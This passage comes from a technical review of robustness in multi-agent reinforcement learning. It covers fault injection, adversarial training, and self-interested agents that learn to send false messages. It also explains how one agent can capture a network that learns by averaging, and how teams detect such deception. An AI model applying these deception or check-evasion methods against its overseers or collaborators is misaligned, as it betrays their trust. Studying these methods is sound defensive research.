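A spare agent helps only if the others know how to use it. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, tested teams in a simulated factory, where agents visit machines, finish their tasks and leave without blocking one another. The standard cooperative methods had a much worse worst case with 16 agents than with 4, although the researchers had expected larger teams to withstand failures better. However, the test replaced a fixed share of each team, up to three quarters, with bad agents, so larger teams had more of them to cope with. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether 16 agents can absorb one failure better than 4 can.

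Anomaly detection compares what an agent reports or does with what its teammates would expect. It suits faults because a threshold set on past errors stays valid. However, false alarms are a problem because faults are rare. Suppose one reading in a thousand is faulty, and a detector catches 95% of faulty readings and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. About 9% of its alarms will be real. If a team excluded a member at every alarm, most of the members it excluded would be healthy, so it is better to wait for several alarms or ask for a second reading.

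Shi and colleagues build detection into the policy. Their networks use attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each part of the input. When an agent fails, the training program replaces its observation in the critic with an extreme value and changes the communication status its teammates receive to "fault". After a failure in the chase task, the surviving agents' critics gave less weight to the failed agent. But because the program explicitly marks the fault, the networks only have to learn how to respond to it. A sensor that drifts slowly, or an agent that keeps moving but makes poor choices, would be much harder to notice.

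Their experiments also show why a team should not always ignore a faulty member. In one version of the task, the failed agent carried something valuable, and a teammate had to go back and touch it before resuming the chase. That teammate's policy put all its attention on the failed agent's position until the recovery was complete.

Lin and colleagues suggest that agents could detect unannounced misbehaviour by estimating their teammates' rewards or the values of their actions, and suspecting those whose choices do not fit the estimates. They did not test the idea. It might catch an agent acting at random, but it would not reveal whether a fault or an attacker was responsible.

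### Injecting faults during training

Fault injection means deliberately making agents malfunction during training so that the others learn to cope. A mild form can occur by accident. Li and colleagues found that teams trained with MADDPG were more robust to disturbed actions than teams trained with two other common algorithms, MAPPO and HAPPO. They attribute this to the random noise that MADDPG adds to actions throughout training for exploration. The MAPPO and HAPPO teams were more robust to disturbed observations, so the benefit seems to depend on where the training noise enters.

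Shi and colleagues describe a practical difficulty with deliberately injecting faults. The steps before a fault are much alike from one episode to the next, while the steps after it vary with which agent failed and when. If the algorithm samples its stored experience evenly, it spends much of its time on situations it has already learned to handle. They therefore sample a step more often if the networks still make large errors on it.

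Earlier work used saboteurs to represent failures. *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) gave each agent a counterpart trained to minimise the team's reward, so the counterparts are malicious by this report's definition. Its scheme, ARTS, replaces a fixed share of the team with these counterparts in each episode and trains both sides at once. ARTS needs only 2N policies for N agents, far fewer than training separately against every possible combination of failures. The 2021 scheme, RADAR, picks a new share at random in each phase of training, so designers don't have to guess how many agents will fail.

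The counterparts can also be used to test other teams. Phan and colleagues measured how often a sound agent failed to finish its tasks when teamed with them. The strongest counterparts caused failure in 67% of cases in teams of four and 71% in teams of eight. Randomly acting agents caused the fewest failures, with a rate above 50% only in the larger teams. This comparison exaggerates how much more disruptive the trained counterparts are, because they made up at least three quarters of the team, while the random agents made up half. A team that passes such a test may still have undetected flaws.

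### MARTA

Mguni and colleagues' method, MARTA, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, learns when a fault would do the most damage and injects it there. During training it adds two learners to the team, the Switcher and the Adversary, and each step runs as follows:

1. Every agent proposes its normal action.
2. The Adversary proposes a faulty action for every agent. The faulty actions are either random or chosen to do the most harm, depending on the experiment.
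3. The Switcher picks a number from 0 to N. If it picks 0, the team acts normally. If it picks i, agent i carries out its faulty action and the rest carry on with their own.
4. The team receives its reward R. The Adversary receives −R. The Switcher also receives −R, but pays a cost c if it has caused a fault.

The team maximises the expected discounted sum of R. The Switcher maximises

−E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, **a**ₜ) + c·1ₜ)],

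where 1ₜ is 1 if an agent fails at step t and 0 otherwise. A fault is therefore worth causing only if it lowers the team's return by more than c. Suppose a stalled robot costs the team 1 unit of return in an open area and 6 units at a junction. With c = 2, the Switcher stalls robots only at the junction. With c = 0.5 it stalls them in both places, and with c = 7 it leaves them alone. In Traffic Junction, a grid of roads on which agents must avoid collisions, the trained Switcher did concentrate its faults at intersections and at the points where agents enter and leave. Where a suitable c is hard to choose, a variant called MARTA-B sets a budget for the total number of faults and has the Switcher keep track of what remains.

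The convergence proof rests on a rule for the value of a state, v(s). It is the smaller of two quantities:

- max over **a** of [R(s, **a**) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, **a**, s′) v(s′)], the value if everyone acts as intended
- c + min over i and aᵢ of [max over the others' actions of Q(s, **a**)], the value if the most damaging agent takes its most damaging action and the others respond as well as they can

Q(s, **a**) is the expected return after joint action **a** in state s. When the update rule is applied to two different guesses at the value function, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its size, so repeated updates converge to a single value function. Mguni and colleagues prove that this value is the same whether the team or the Switcher commits to its policy first, and that a form of Q-learning converges to it.

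The proof covers both tables of values and functions that are linear in their parameters, but not the deep networks in the experiments. In the linear case, the error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times that of the best linear approximation, or about 7 times for γ = 0.99. The rule also favors the team, because the healthy agents choose their actions after the faulty agent's action is known, while real teammates have to act at the same time.

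The experiments added MARTA to two standard algorithms. VDN estimates the team's value as a sum of the agents' individual values, and QMIX combines them through a learned network. Besides Traffic Junction, the tasks were Level-Based Foraging (LBF), where agents must cooperate to collect heavy items, the pursuit game SimpleTag, and three StarCraft maps from the SMAC benchmark. At each step, one agent malfunctioned with a set probability. In the easiest tests it was always the same agent, and in harder ones the program drew a new agent each time. The hardest tests used a different pattern of faults from the one in training. The table gives the average final return over three training runs, with faults present.

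| Task | QMIX | With MARTA | Gain | VDN | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | 11.1% | −40.1 | −24.9 | 37.8% |
| LBF | 0.65 | 0.94 | 44.6% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 3.2% |
| SimpleTag | 395 | 480 | 21.4% | 347 | 420 | 21.2% |
| SMAC, 3 units | 1.14 | 2.45 | 114.9% | 2.57 | 5.57 | 116.7% |
| SMAC, 8 units | 4.18 | 4.57 | 9.3% | 5.08 | 5.58 | 9.8% |
| SMAC, 5 units of two types | 4.87 | 6.08 | 24.8% | 6.05 | 7.31 | 20.8% |

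MARTA does better in every comparison, but the percentage gains need careful interpretation. The 116.7% gain is measured from a low average of 2.57 with a standard deviation of 3.14, and three runs are too few to estimate its size reliably. In LBF, plain VDN matched QMIX with MARTA even though VDN faced faults twice as often, so changing the algorithm helped as much there as adding the new training method. With QMIX at the same fault rate, the gain falls from 115% on the map with three units to 9% on the map with eight, as one would expect if a larger team can absorb a single failure without special training.

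A variant that injected faults at random moments did much worse than the learned Switcher, which supports the central idea. Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with two methods for training against adversaries. In SimpleTag it beat M3DDPG, a version of MADDPG in which each agent prepares for hostile behaviour from all the others. It roughly equalled EIR, the method from Li, Guo and colleagues' paper on Byzantine robustness, when the same agent failed in training and testing, and did better than EIR when any agent might fail at any moment.

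MARTA adds no running time after training, because the Switcher and the Adversary are no longer needed. Training can be slower, and in Traffic Junction the QMIX version lagged behind plain QMIX for much of the early phase. The returns in the table all come from tests with faults, so they don't show whether MARTA lowers returns when nothing breaks. MARTA also overrides only actions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, robustness to disturbed actions did not reliably carry over to disturbed observations, so a team trained with MARTA may still be vulnerable to a faulty sensor. The comparisons also did not include a baseline tuned for robustness. Li and colleagues raised robustness by about 35% on average through better training settings alone. Their tasks and measures were different, but a method with a gain of 10 or 20% should also have to outperform a baseline tuned in that way.

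### Should a team treat every fault as an attack?

Faults can be modelled as attacks because an attacker with control of one agent could choose any behaviour that a fault might produce. If a team is sure of a return of 50 against the worst behaviour, it will get at least 50 on average against any fault in one agent, so nobody needs to know how agents usually fail. He and colleagues apply this approach to sensors by giving every agent an opponent that alters its view of the state. They use the same model for measurement errors and malicious attacks.

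The guarantee holds only for faults within the limits set for the attacker. In the work of He and colleagues, opponents can move the observed state only a short distance ε from the true one, which is a common restriction. A rangefinder stuck at zero may produce an error much larger than ε. Attackers often keep their changes small to avoid detection, but a broken sensor's errors can be any size. A team made robust to small attacks could therefore still fail when a sensor breaks.

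Preparing for the worst also makes a team cautious. For example, a narrow aisle might give a return of 10 normally and 2 if a robot breaks down at the worst moment, while a detour gives 7 and 6. A team trained with maximin, which prepares it for the adversary that hurts it most, would take the detour. If such breakdowns happen in 5% of episodes, the average return is 9.6 for the aisle and 6.95 for the detour. The detour has the higher average return only if breakdowns happen in more than about 43% of episodes.

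Agents in Phan and colleagues' factory showed the same caution. Those trained with three quarters of the team against them coped well with saboteurs but completed fewer tasks alongside reliable partners, because they could not tell the two apart and tended to avoid everyone. Mguni and colleagues argue in their slides that a constantly active adversary is often the wrong model of a fault, because real failures are sparse and a team wastes effort defending against harmless ones.

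Training against an extreme worst case can even fail to make agents robust. M3DDPG did worse than Shi and colleagues' fault-tolerant method in every scenario with a dead agent. It also had the poorest worst-case results of all the methods that Phan and colleagues tested in 2021. They explain that if each agent must assume all the others are hostile, the task may be impossible, and the agents then learn little from training. These failures are therefore stronger evidence against assuming too many attackers than against planning for attacks at all. RADAR, which varies the number of saboteurs, had the best worst-case results in three of four settings and tied in the other. It lost only a little performance with cooperative partners, and none in the factory with 16 agents.

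For faults, attacks are more useful for testing a team than as a constant part of its training. A learned attacker can find a damaging breakdown that random trials would rarely produce, and engineers can then judge how likely it is. In training, the number and timing of failures should vary, and many episodes should have none. If the team may also face a real adversary, engineers can't safely rely on how likely a breakdown is, because an attacker will cause rare breakdowns on purpose.

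## Self-interested agents

A team can include a self-interested agent without having been attacked. Engineers may give an agent its own reward and a learning rule that ignores the others, or the agents may come from different owners. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) describes the second case in network defence, where third parties manage different parts of one network and their agents may hoard resources at the expense of the whole. A self-interested agent gets no reward from its teammates' losses themselves, but it will deceive them if doing so brings it reward.

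### How a selfish agent learns to lie

Blumenkamp and Prorok add a self-interested agent to a cooperative team whose networks are frozen, and train it only on its own reward. The agent has its own encoder and its own way of combining messages, but it uses the team's communication channel, and the other agents' networks process its messages as they would a teammate's.

An ordinary selfish learner adjusts the probabilities of its own actions. The intruder, agent k, follows a broader gradient:

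gₖ = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | **z**) × Aₖ(s) ]

The index j runs over all the agents, **z** is their joint observation, and Aₖ is the intruder's advantage, meaning how much better its own return is than expected. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the intruder's parameters only. The teammates' parameters are frozen, but their action probabilities depend on the messages they receive, and therefore on the intruder's encoder. If a teammate turns away from a corridor and the intruder then does better than expected, the update changes the intruder's messages so that the teammate turns away more often. Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that, under standard conditions, this rule converges to a local maximum of the intruder's expected return.

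The rule has no term for truth or for the other agents' returns. Honest reporting is one of many possible settings of the encoder, and training keeps it only if it increases the intruder's own return. The rule does require detailed knowledge of the teammates' networks, because the intruder has to differentiate through them. An agent without that access could probably still learn to mislead by trial and error, but Blumenkamp and Prorok did not test this.

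### What lying earns, and what it costs the others

The experiments also used a third task, split coverage, in which a wall with a single gap divides the grid. Six agents start on the left and earn rewards only for new cells on the right. In path planning, each of the 16 agents earns 1 for every step, out of 50, that it spends at its own goal. The agents don't see each other's positions, so they have to coordinate through messages. The table gives the average return per agent over 100 test episodes.

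| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Cooperative team without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Intruder that communicates | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Its teammates | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Intruder that cannot communicate | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Its teammates | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Intruder after the team retrains | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
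| Its teammates | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

Communication raises the self-interested agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. Without communication, it gets a lower return than its teammates in every task, so its advantage comes from deceptive messages rather than selfish movement.

The teammates' losses have the same main cause. In coverage, their average falls by 21.5, and 13.0 of that is the difference between a self-interested agent that stays silent and one that communicates. Piazza and Behzadan (2023) confirmed this in their own coverage runs in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*. When they made the self-interested agent send correct messages, the team did about as well as when that agent sent nothing.

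How much the others lose for each point the intruder gains depends on the task. In coverage, the intruder gains 58 points from being able to communicate, and its five teammates lose 65 in total. In split coverage it gains 63 and they lose 64, so lying there almost entirely transfers points from them to the intruder. In path planning the intruder gains 20 points while its fifteen teammates lose 287, perhaps because agents that yield to it also get in one another's way. The intruder's objective neither rewards nor penalizes its teammates' losses, so even a loss fourteen times its own gain can arise without any aim to harm them.

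The results behind these averages varied widely between test episodes. In path planning, the silent intruder averaged 17.8, with a standard deviation of 19.8. The standard deviations don't show how much a second training run would change the averages.

### Reading the messages

The messages are lists of numbers, so showing that they are false takes some work. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network, which they call an interpreter, on 50,000 pairs of observations and messages from cooperative agents. It learned to reconstruct each observation from its message. They then applied it to the intruder's messages and compared the reconstructions with what the intruder had actually observed.

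They scored the reconstructions by mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect match. The published examples show a clear difference:

| Task | Cooperative agent | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Split coverage | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Path planning | 1.00 | 0.32 |

In the coverage tasks, the intruder's decoded messages misreported the ground it had covered. In path planning they gave a false goal.

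A low score alone proves only that the intruder uses a different code, since an agent that reported honestly in a new code would also score badly. But the teammates' networks still decode every message using the old code, so the interpreter's output is close to what a teammate would infer from the message. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a second interpreter on the combined data inside each receiver, to recover that agent's estimate of what the whole team had covered. When the intruder's messages were switched on, those estimates became false. Together with the change in the teammates' returns, this is good evidence that the messages mislead the teammates.

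### Why there must be something to compete for

Blumenkamp and Prorok then removed the competition by putting the intruder alone in the left half of a divided grid and its teammates in the right half, with messages still passing between them. The intruder learned to cover its own side, and switching its messages on or off made no difference to any agent's return. When they put it in the right half with the others, its messages affected returns again.

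If a teammate's action cannot affect the intruder's return, Aₖ doesn't depend on aⱼ. The expected value of that teammate's term in the gradient is then zero, because the probabilities of its actions always sum to one, so any changes in them cancel out. Training therefore doesn't push the intruder towards either lying or telling the truth.

Designers can use this by dividing the resource in advance, for instance by giving each robot its own zone. A robot then gains nothing by lying about its coverage. However, a robot that finishes early can't help in a neighbour's zone unless someone redraws the boundaries. Some resources, such as a junction or a charging point, are also hard to divide this way.

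### Retraining with the intruder present

If the team can resume training alongside the intruder, it recovers 71% of its loss in coverage, 88% in split coverage and 90% in path planning. The intruder is then worse off than if it had never been able to communicate. In coverage it gets 32.9, compared with 45.5 when silent. The teammates have therefore probably done more than learn to ignore its messages. They may also have adapted to its movements and begun to reach contested cells first.

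The result is weaker than it looks because it depends on which side learns last. The intruder learned against a team with fixed policies, and the team was then retrained. Piazza and Behzadan, who repeated the procedure, state that they kept the intruder's policy fixed while the team adapted. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to future work. If the intruder could learn again, it might find new lies that work against the retrained team. Retraining also requires accurate rewards after deployment, which many deployed systems don't receive.

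### Capturing a network that learns by averaging

In the networked scheme that Figura and colleagues attacked, a selfish agent only has to skip one step, averaging its parameters with its neighbours'. It doesn't need to learn to send them false information.

Suppose two honest agents hold the value 0 and a third holds 9. In each round, an honest agent replaces its value with the average of all three. If the third agent averages too, everyone holds 3 after one round and stays there. If it keeps its 9, the other two move as follows:

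1. (0 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 3
2. (3 + 3 + 9) / 3 = 5
3. (5 + 5 + 9) / 3 ≈ 6.33

The gap between the honest agents' values and 9 shrinks by a third in every round, so their values converge to 9. With n agents, each round multiplies the gap by (n − 1)/n. Halving the gap takes about two rounds in a team of three and 69 in a team of a hundred, so a larger team slows the convergence but does not prevent it.

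Real agents also learn from their own rewards between rounds, which pulls their values back toward 0. If this learning moves each honest agent's value a fraction α of the way to 0 before each averaging step, the two honest agents settle at 9/(1 + 2α), which is 7.5 for α = 0.1 and 8.82 for α = 0.01. This limit approaches 9 as α shrinks, so the shrinking learning steps that let an honest network converge also let the self-interested agent bring the other two all the way to its own value.

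Figura and colleagues prove this for the full algorithm. Each agent estimates the team's reward as λᵀf(s, **a**) and the value of a state as vᵀφ(s), where f and φ are fixed lists of features. For any fixed joint policy, every agent's λ and v converge with probability one to the unique solutions of

Fᵀ D₁ (R − Fλ) = 0 and Φᵀ D₂ (R_π + γPΦv − Φv) = 0.

F and Φ hold the features of every state-action pair and every state, D₁ and D₂ weight them by how often each pair or state occurs, and P gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. R and R_π are the adversary's expected rewards for each state-action pair and each state. Only the adversary's rewards appear in the equations, whereas an honest network would use the team average. A second theorem shows that the policies, which learn more slowly, converge to stable points of an update based on these estimates. The whole network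 therefore moves towards a local maximum of the adversary's return, within the accuracy of the linear estimates.

The proof assumes that:

- Policies give every action a positive probability, vary smoothly with their parameters and keep them within bounds. Under any such policy, the team can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period.
- Rewards are bounded.
- Each agent's averaging weights sum to one, the weights in use stay above a fixed minimum, and the network is connected on average over time.
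- The features are bounded, and none duplicates a combination of others.
- Learning steps shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.
- There is exactly one adversary.

The experiment went beyond the linear case by using neural networks with two hidden layers. Five agents moved on a 6 × 6 grid, each with its own target cell. Each agent's reward was the negative sum of its distance from its target and the number of agents it collided with. All five communicated with one another and gave every agent a weight of one fifth. After 200 training episodes, an honest team reached all five targets. When one agent skipped the averaging, it reached its own target, but the other four did not reach theirs.

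The adversary's reward depends on the other agents only through collisions. The captured agents could therefore learn from it only to keep out of the way, and the shared estimates did not direct them to their own targets. The adversary gained little, since it would have done nearly as well in an honest team. So although removing competition made lying pointless in the divided grid, it would not protect this kind of network. The weakness is in the averaging rule, which later work on Byzantine agents repairs.

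### How these errors differ from a sensor's

A self-interested agent's false messages are systematically biased towards whatever gets its teammates out of its way. These messages benefit the agent, whereas a broken sensor's errors lack this bias and benefit the agent only by chance.

For a designer, the most useful property of a self-interested agent's errors is that they respond to incentives. The intruder's messages stopped doing harm once it had nothing to win, whereas a broken encoder could have misled the agents across the wall just as before. Engineers can therefore test a suspect agent by changing its reward, letting it continue to learn, and checking whether its errors change. Errors caused by a fault will stay the same. The test is uninformative if the agent's policy is frozen.

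### Sharing rewards

If designers control the rewards, they can give each agent a stake in the others' success. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how large that stake has to be. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

R′ᵢ = s Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ Rⱼ, summed over the other agents.

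At s = 1 every agent is purely selfish, and at s = 1/n all agents have the same team reward. The "self-interest level" is the largest s at which agents cooperate fully.

They estimated it in simulated games with seven agents. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow faster when more of them remain, and a patch picked bare never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, which earns no direct reward. The researchers first trained agents without sharing, and the agents in Commons Harvest learned to strip the patches. They then lowered s in stages. In Commons Harvest, the group's total reward rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up, the agents cooperated fully at about s = 0.25. In recordings of Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner, picking no apples and receiving only its share of the other agents' rewards.

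In terms of the weights a and b, these thresholds require an agent to value a teammate's reward at about 0.4 of its own in Commons Harvest and 0.5 in Clean Up. The dilemma can therefore disappear without agents becoming fully cooperative, but a small stake in teammates' rewards isn't enough. The estimates rest on five training runs per setting and a coarse grid of values for s. Agents that had not already learned to act selfishly learned to cooperate at slightly higher values of s.

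Reward sharing requires every agent to accept the contract and learn under it. This is realistic when one operator runs the whole fleet or when the owners sign an agreement. Reward sharing has no effect on an agent whose owner ignores the transfers.

### Penalties and payments

Teammates can also discourage selfishness by punishing it. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) let agents fine one another at a cost to the punisher. One test is a public goods game in which five agents each hold 1 unit. Contributions are tripled and split equally, so an agent that contributes its unit gets back 0.6 of it and loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines a defector δ, contributing is the better choice once 4δ exceeds 0.4, or δ exceeds 0.1. In the experiments, a fine of 0.2 worked only when the cost of punishing was low, while 0.3 worked at every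 cost tested. Learning agents seem to need a larger fine than the calculated minimum.

In their method, each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. It sets larger fines for greater predicted harm, and punishes less often if earlier fines have not reduced the defections. In a coin-collecting game, replacing the trained network with a random one cut the total reward from 24.6 to 0.01. Punishing less often made almost no difference among learning agents, which soon stopped defecting, but it reduced the punisher's losses against opponents programmed always to defect. However, it also lets an agent that keeps defecting long enough avoid most of its fines. Because the network predicts harm and not intent, the method would also fine a faulty agent.

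A fixed fine can stop working when the rewards change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents exchange the differences between their rewards. In its example, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. An agent that does at least as well as it expected announces its reward to its neighbour. The neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The announcer then adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If the victim has been exploited throughout, the difference is −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the victim with 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten also multiplies the transfer by ten, whereas a fixed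 fine would have to be reset.

This approach is vulnerable because agents report their own rewards. A defector could pay nothing by reporting a reward of −3 instead of 0. To prevent this, the designers would need to verify rewards or make honest reporting in each agent's interest.

The second option belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes transfers that make truthful, team-oriented behaviour an equilibrium. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) defines truthfulness as a condition on rewards, under which an agent does best by making its observation and reporting it accurately if all the others are honest. This definition does not cover cases where several agents lie together.

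Payments also depend on how well the team can detect lies. In the invented coverage example, the large false claim earned the sender 8 extra cells. Suppose checks catch half of such claims and wrongly flag 10% of honest reports. A fine of F cells deters the lie only if 0.5F − 0.1F exceeds 8, so F must be more than 20. An honest agent would then lose an average of over 2 cells per report to false alarms, from an income of 10.

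### Contesting the resource

Teams that care about fairness are especially easy to exploit, because their better-off members yield to the worst-off. Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, studied this in a game where six agents each choose to claim or yield a unit of a resource at each of 100 steps. A lone claimant gets the whole unit. If m ≥ 2 agents claim it, a fraction c is wasted and each claimant gets (1 − c)/m. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the worst-off agent.

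Against a single free-rider, a teammate that yields gets nothing and one that contests gets (1 − c)/2. With c = 0.5, contesting raises the teammate's payoff from 0 to 0.25 and penalises the free-rider by cutting its payoff from 1 to 0.25. But contesting wastes the resource when everyone is honest, so each agent has to infer from the others' behaviour whether the team has a free-rider.

Savcı trained teams to do this in two ways, against an agent that always claims and against a growing pool of agents that had learned to exploit earlier versions of the team. The table shows the free-rider's take as a multiple of its fair share, where 1 is fair and 6 is everything.

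| Waste c | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent in training, tested against a new learner | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Pool in training, tested against a new learner | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Pool in training, tested against constant claiming | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

In Savcı's comparison, two other ways of supplying a learning opponent did about as well as the pool, so the opponent's ability to learn seems to matter more than the variety of opponents. The coverage team recovered by training against one fixed intruder, so it may still be vulnerable to a new one.

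The last row shows the limit of the defence. A learning free-rider finds that claims bring retaliation, so it mostly waits to claim until the final quarter of the episode, when there is little time left to retaliate. An agent that always claims is not deterred, and contesting it at c = 0.9 returns only 0.05 of a unit. Large teams are also slow to notice a lone free-rider. When Savcı put the six-agent policy into a team of 24 with c = 0.9, the free-rider took 8.8 times its fair share. Agents cannot lie in this game because they all see one another's claims and totals, which are the kind of information that the false messages in the coverage task concern.

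### Checking claims against actions

Piazza and Behzadan catch lies by comparing what an agent reports with what it does. Their method requires teammates to send their raw observations instead of encoded messages, and works because all the honest agents share one policy:

1. An agent receives a teammate's observation and sees the teammate's next action.
2. It uses the team's own value estimates to work out how much worse that action is than the best one, supposing the observation is true.
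3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it counts the action as inconsistent and lowers its trust in the sender. Consistent actions raise it.
4. It uses or ignores the sender's later messages according to that trust.

In the coverage task, this check on actions did about as well as a filter trained to recognise normal messages. After the team had retrained with the intruder present, the filter became ineffective because the honest agents' messages had changed too. The check on actions still worked, since it doesn't depend on what messages usually look like. However, it classed honest agents as untrustworthy more often than it classed the intruder as trustworthy, and it relied on a third party to verify where each agent was. Mitchell and colleagues filtered messages from the same kind of agent in a different way, and their results depend on what the agent knows about the filter.

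A consistency check makes it harder for an agent to benefit from lying by comparing its movements with those of an honest agent that had the same map. Suppose an agent falsely reports a region as covered so that it can collect the cells there itself. To pass the check, it would have to stay away from that region and give up the cells. However, the intruder in these tests learned to lie without the check in place, so it is still unknown whether an agent trained against the check would find lies that pass it and still benefit the agent.

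## Disruptive and malicious agents

Many papers do not distinguish malicious agents, which minimise the team's return, from disruptive agents, which are rewarded for causing a particular hindrance such as delay. The two would act alike in some tasks, but they can require different defences.

### Rewarding an agent for delay

In *AdverSAR*, robots search a 20 × 20 grid for targets in unknown positions. The searchers lose 0.1 at every step, gain 10 for each target and another 10 for finding them all, and lose 10 if they run out of time. The adversary gains 0.1 at every step, plus

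r = α Σᵢ Σₘ (|xᵢ − xₘ| + |yᵢ − yₘ|), with α = 1/(N(L + W)).

Here i indexes the N searchers, m indexes the targets they have not yet found, and L and W are the grid's side lengths. The adversary therefore receives the most reward when many targets remain and the searchers are far from them, and it receives no further reward once they have found the last target.

This reward differs from the negative of the team's reward. Suppose two searchers are looking for two targets that lie close together. In one mission, they circle five cells from both targets until time runs out and find neither. In another, they find one target at once, then spend the rest of the mission 30 cells from the other. The team scores 10 points less in the first mission, so a malicious agent would prefer it. But the distance reward is 20/80 = 0.25 per step in the first mission and 60/80 = 0.75 in the second, so the *AdverSAR*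 adversary would prefer the second.

The adversary also falsifies the location of any target it finds. It is unclear how much these false reports mattered, because the agents exchange no messages during a mission. However, a searcher observes whether another agent is within three cells, and in one published run the adversary stayed close to a searcher's path. *AdverSAR* suggests that this kept the searcher from searching new areas.

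As a defence, the designers changed both sides' rewards and trained the team with the adversary present. The searchers earn a reward of 1 whenever one of them steps onto a cell no searcher has visited, and the adversary earns 1 whenever a searcher is on a cell the team has already visited. Training uses no targets, so the searchers cannot memorise target locations. The two sides learn in turn, each against a fixed version of the other.

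At each step, every searcher is on either a new cell or an old one, so the searchers' reward and the adversary's reward add up to the number of searchers. Apart from a small exploration bonus, the adversary therefore minimises the searchers' reward, which makes it malicious in the training task. The same agent is disruptive in the real search, where only finding targets counts.

The table shows the average number of steps the searchers took to find the targets, for two placements of the targets. Each figure averages 12 parallel runs, which stopped at 18,000 steps.

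| Training | Test | Placement A | Placement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two searchers, new rewards | No adversary | 1,625 | 1,302 |
| Three searchers, new rewards | Adversary replaces one searcher | over 18,000 | over 18,000 |
| Two searchers and an adversary, original rewards | Adversary present | over 18,000 | over 18,000 |
| Two searchers and an adversary, new rewards | Adversary present | 290 | 789 |

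The second row is weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because the missing searcher had learned to cover the side of the grid where the targets were. The team might have failed just as badly if that searcher had vanished, but this was not tested. In the third row, the searchers headed for where the targets had been in training, which is a failure to generalise and has little to do with the adversary. The team in the last row was faster than the team with no adversary. Training with an adversary may have made the searchers better explorers, or the adversary may have done little harm. The results support rewarding coverage instead of target-finding, but they do not show how well the team resists deliberate delay.

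### A loose word

The literature has no settled meaning for "disruptive". *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes its attacker as disrupting cooperation, but the attacker chooses the actions that minimise the team's estimated value, so it is malicious. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for an attacker that is disruptive in the sense used here, because it ignores the team's value. This attacker divides the agents into two groups and minimises the mutual information between them, a measure of how much one group's actions reveal about what the other group sees and does. It does this by hiding the parts of one group's observations that reveal most about the other, and by changing actions so that the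 groups' choices are no longer coordinated.

Delaying a team may also be a more realistic aim than defeating it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an attacker with limited powers often cannot disable a team but can make each task take longer, which uses more energy and computing time. Their attacker makes small changes to the agents' observations so that the agents disagree about the state of the world. In Level-Based Foraging, this made episodes up to 285% longer. Smaller changes had much weaker effects, and in a few tests the episodes became slightly shorter.

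### The zero-sum game

Let π be the joint policy of the honest agents and σ the policy of a malicious one. The team's expected return is

J(π, σ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ)].

The honest agents receive R and the malicious agent receives −R, so the two sides' rewards sum to zero. The team's maximin objective is

max over π of [min over σ of J(π, σ)].

The team picks the policy with the highest return against the opponent that would damage that policy most.

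When the honest agents' policies are fixed, the malicious agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. In their work on Byzantine robustness, Li and colleagues use this fact to prove that every fixed team has a worst-case adversary. They also note that a robust team may need to act at random, whereas a fully cooperative team never needs to. Suppose a robot can take either of two aisles and a saboteur can block one of them. The robot's return is 10 if its aisle is open and 2 if it is blocked. A robot that always takes the same aisle is sure of only 2, because the saboteur can learn to block that aisle. If the robot picks an aisle by tossing a coin, its expected return is 6 whichever aisle the saboteur blocks.

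### What malicious agents learn to do

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked StarCraft teams through their observations, their rewards and their actions:

- The observation attack made small changes to what the agents saw, so that each agent's best action looked worse to its network.
- The reward attack took place during training and reversed the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each episode.
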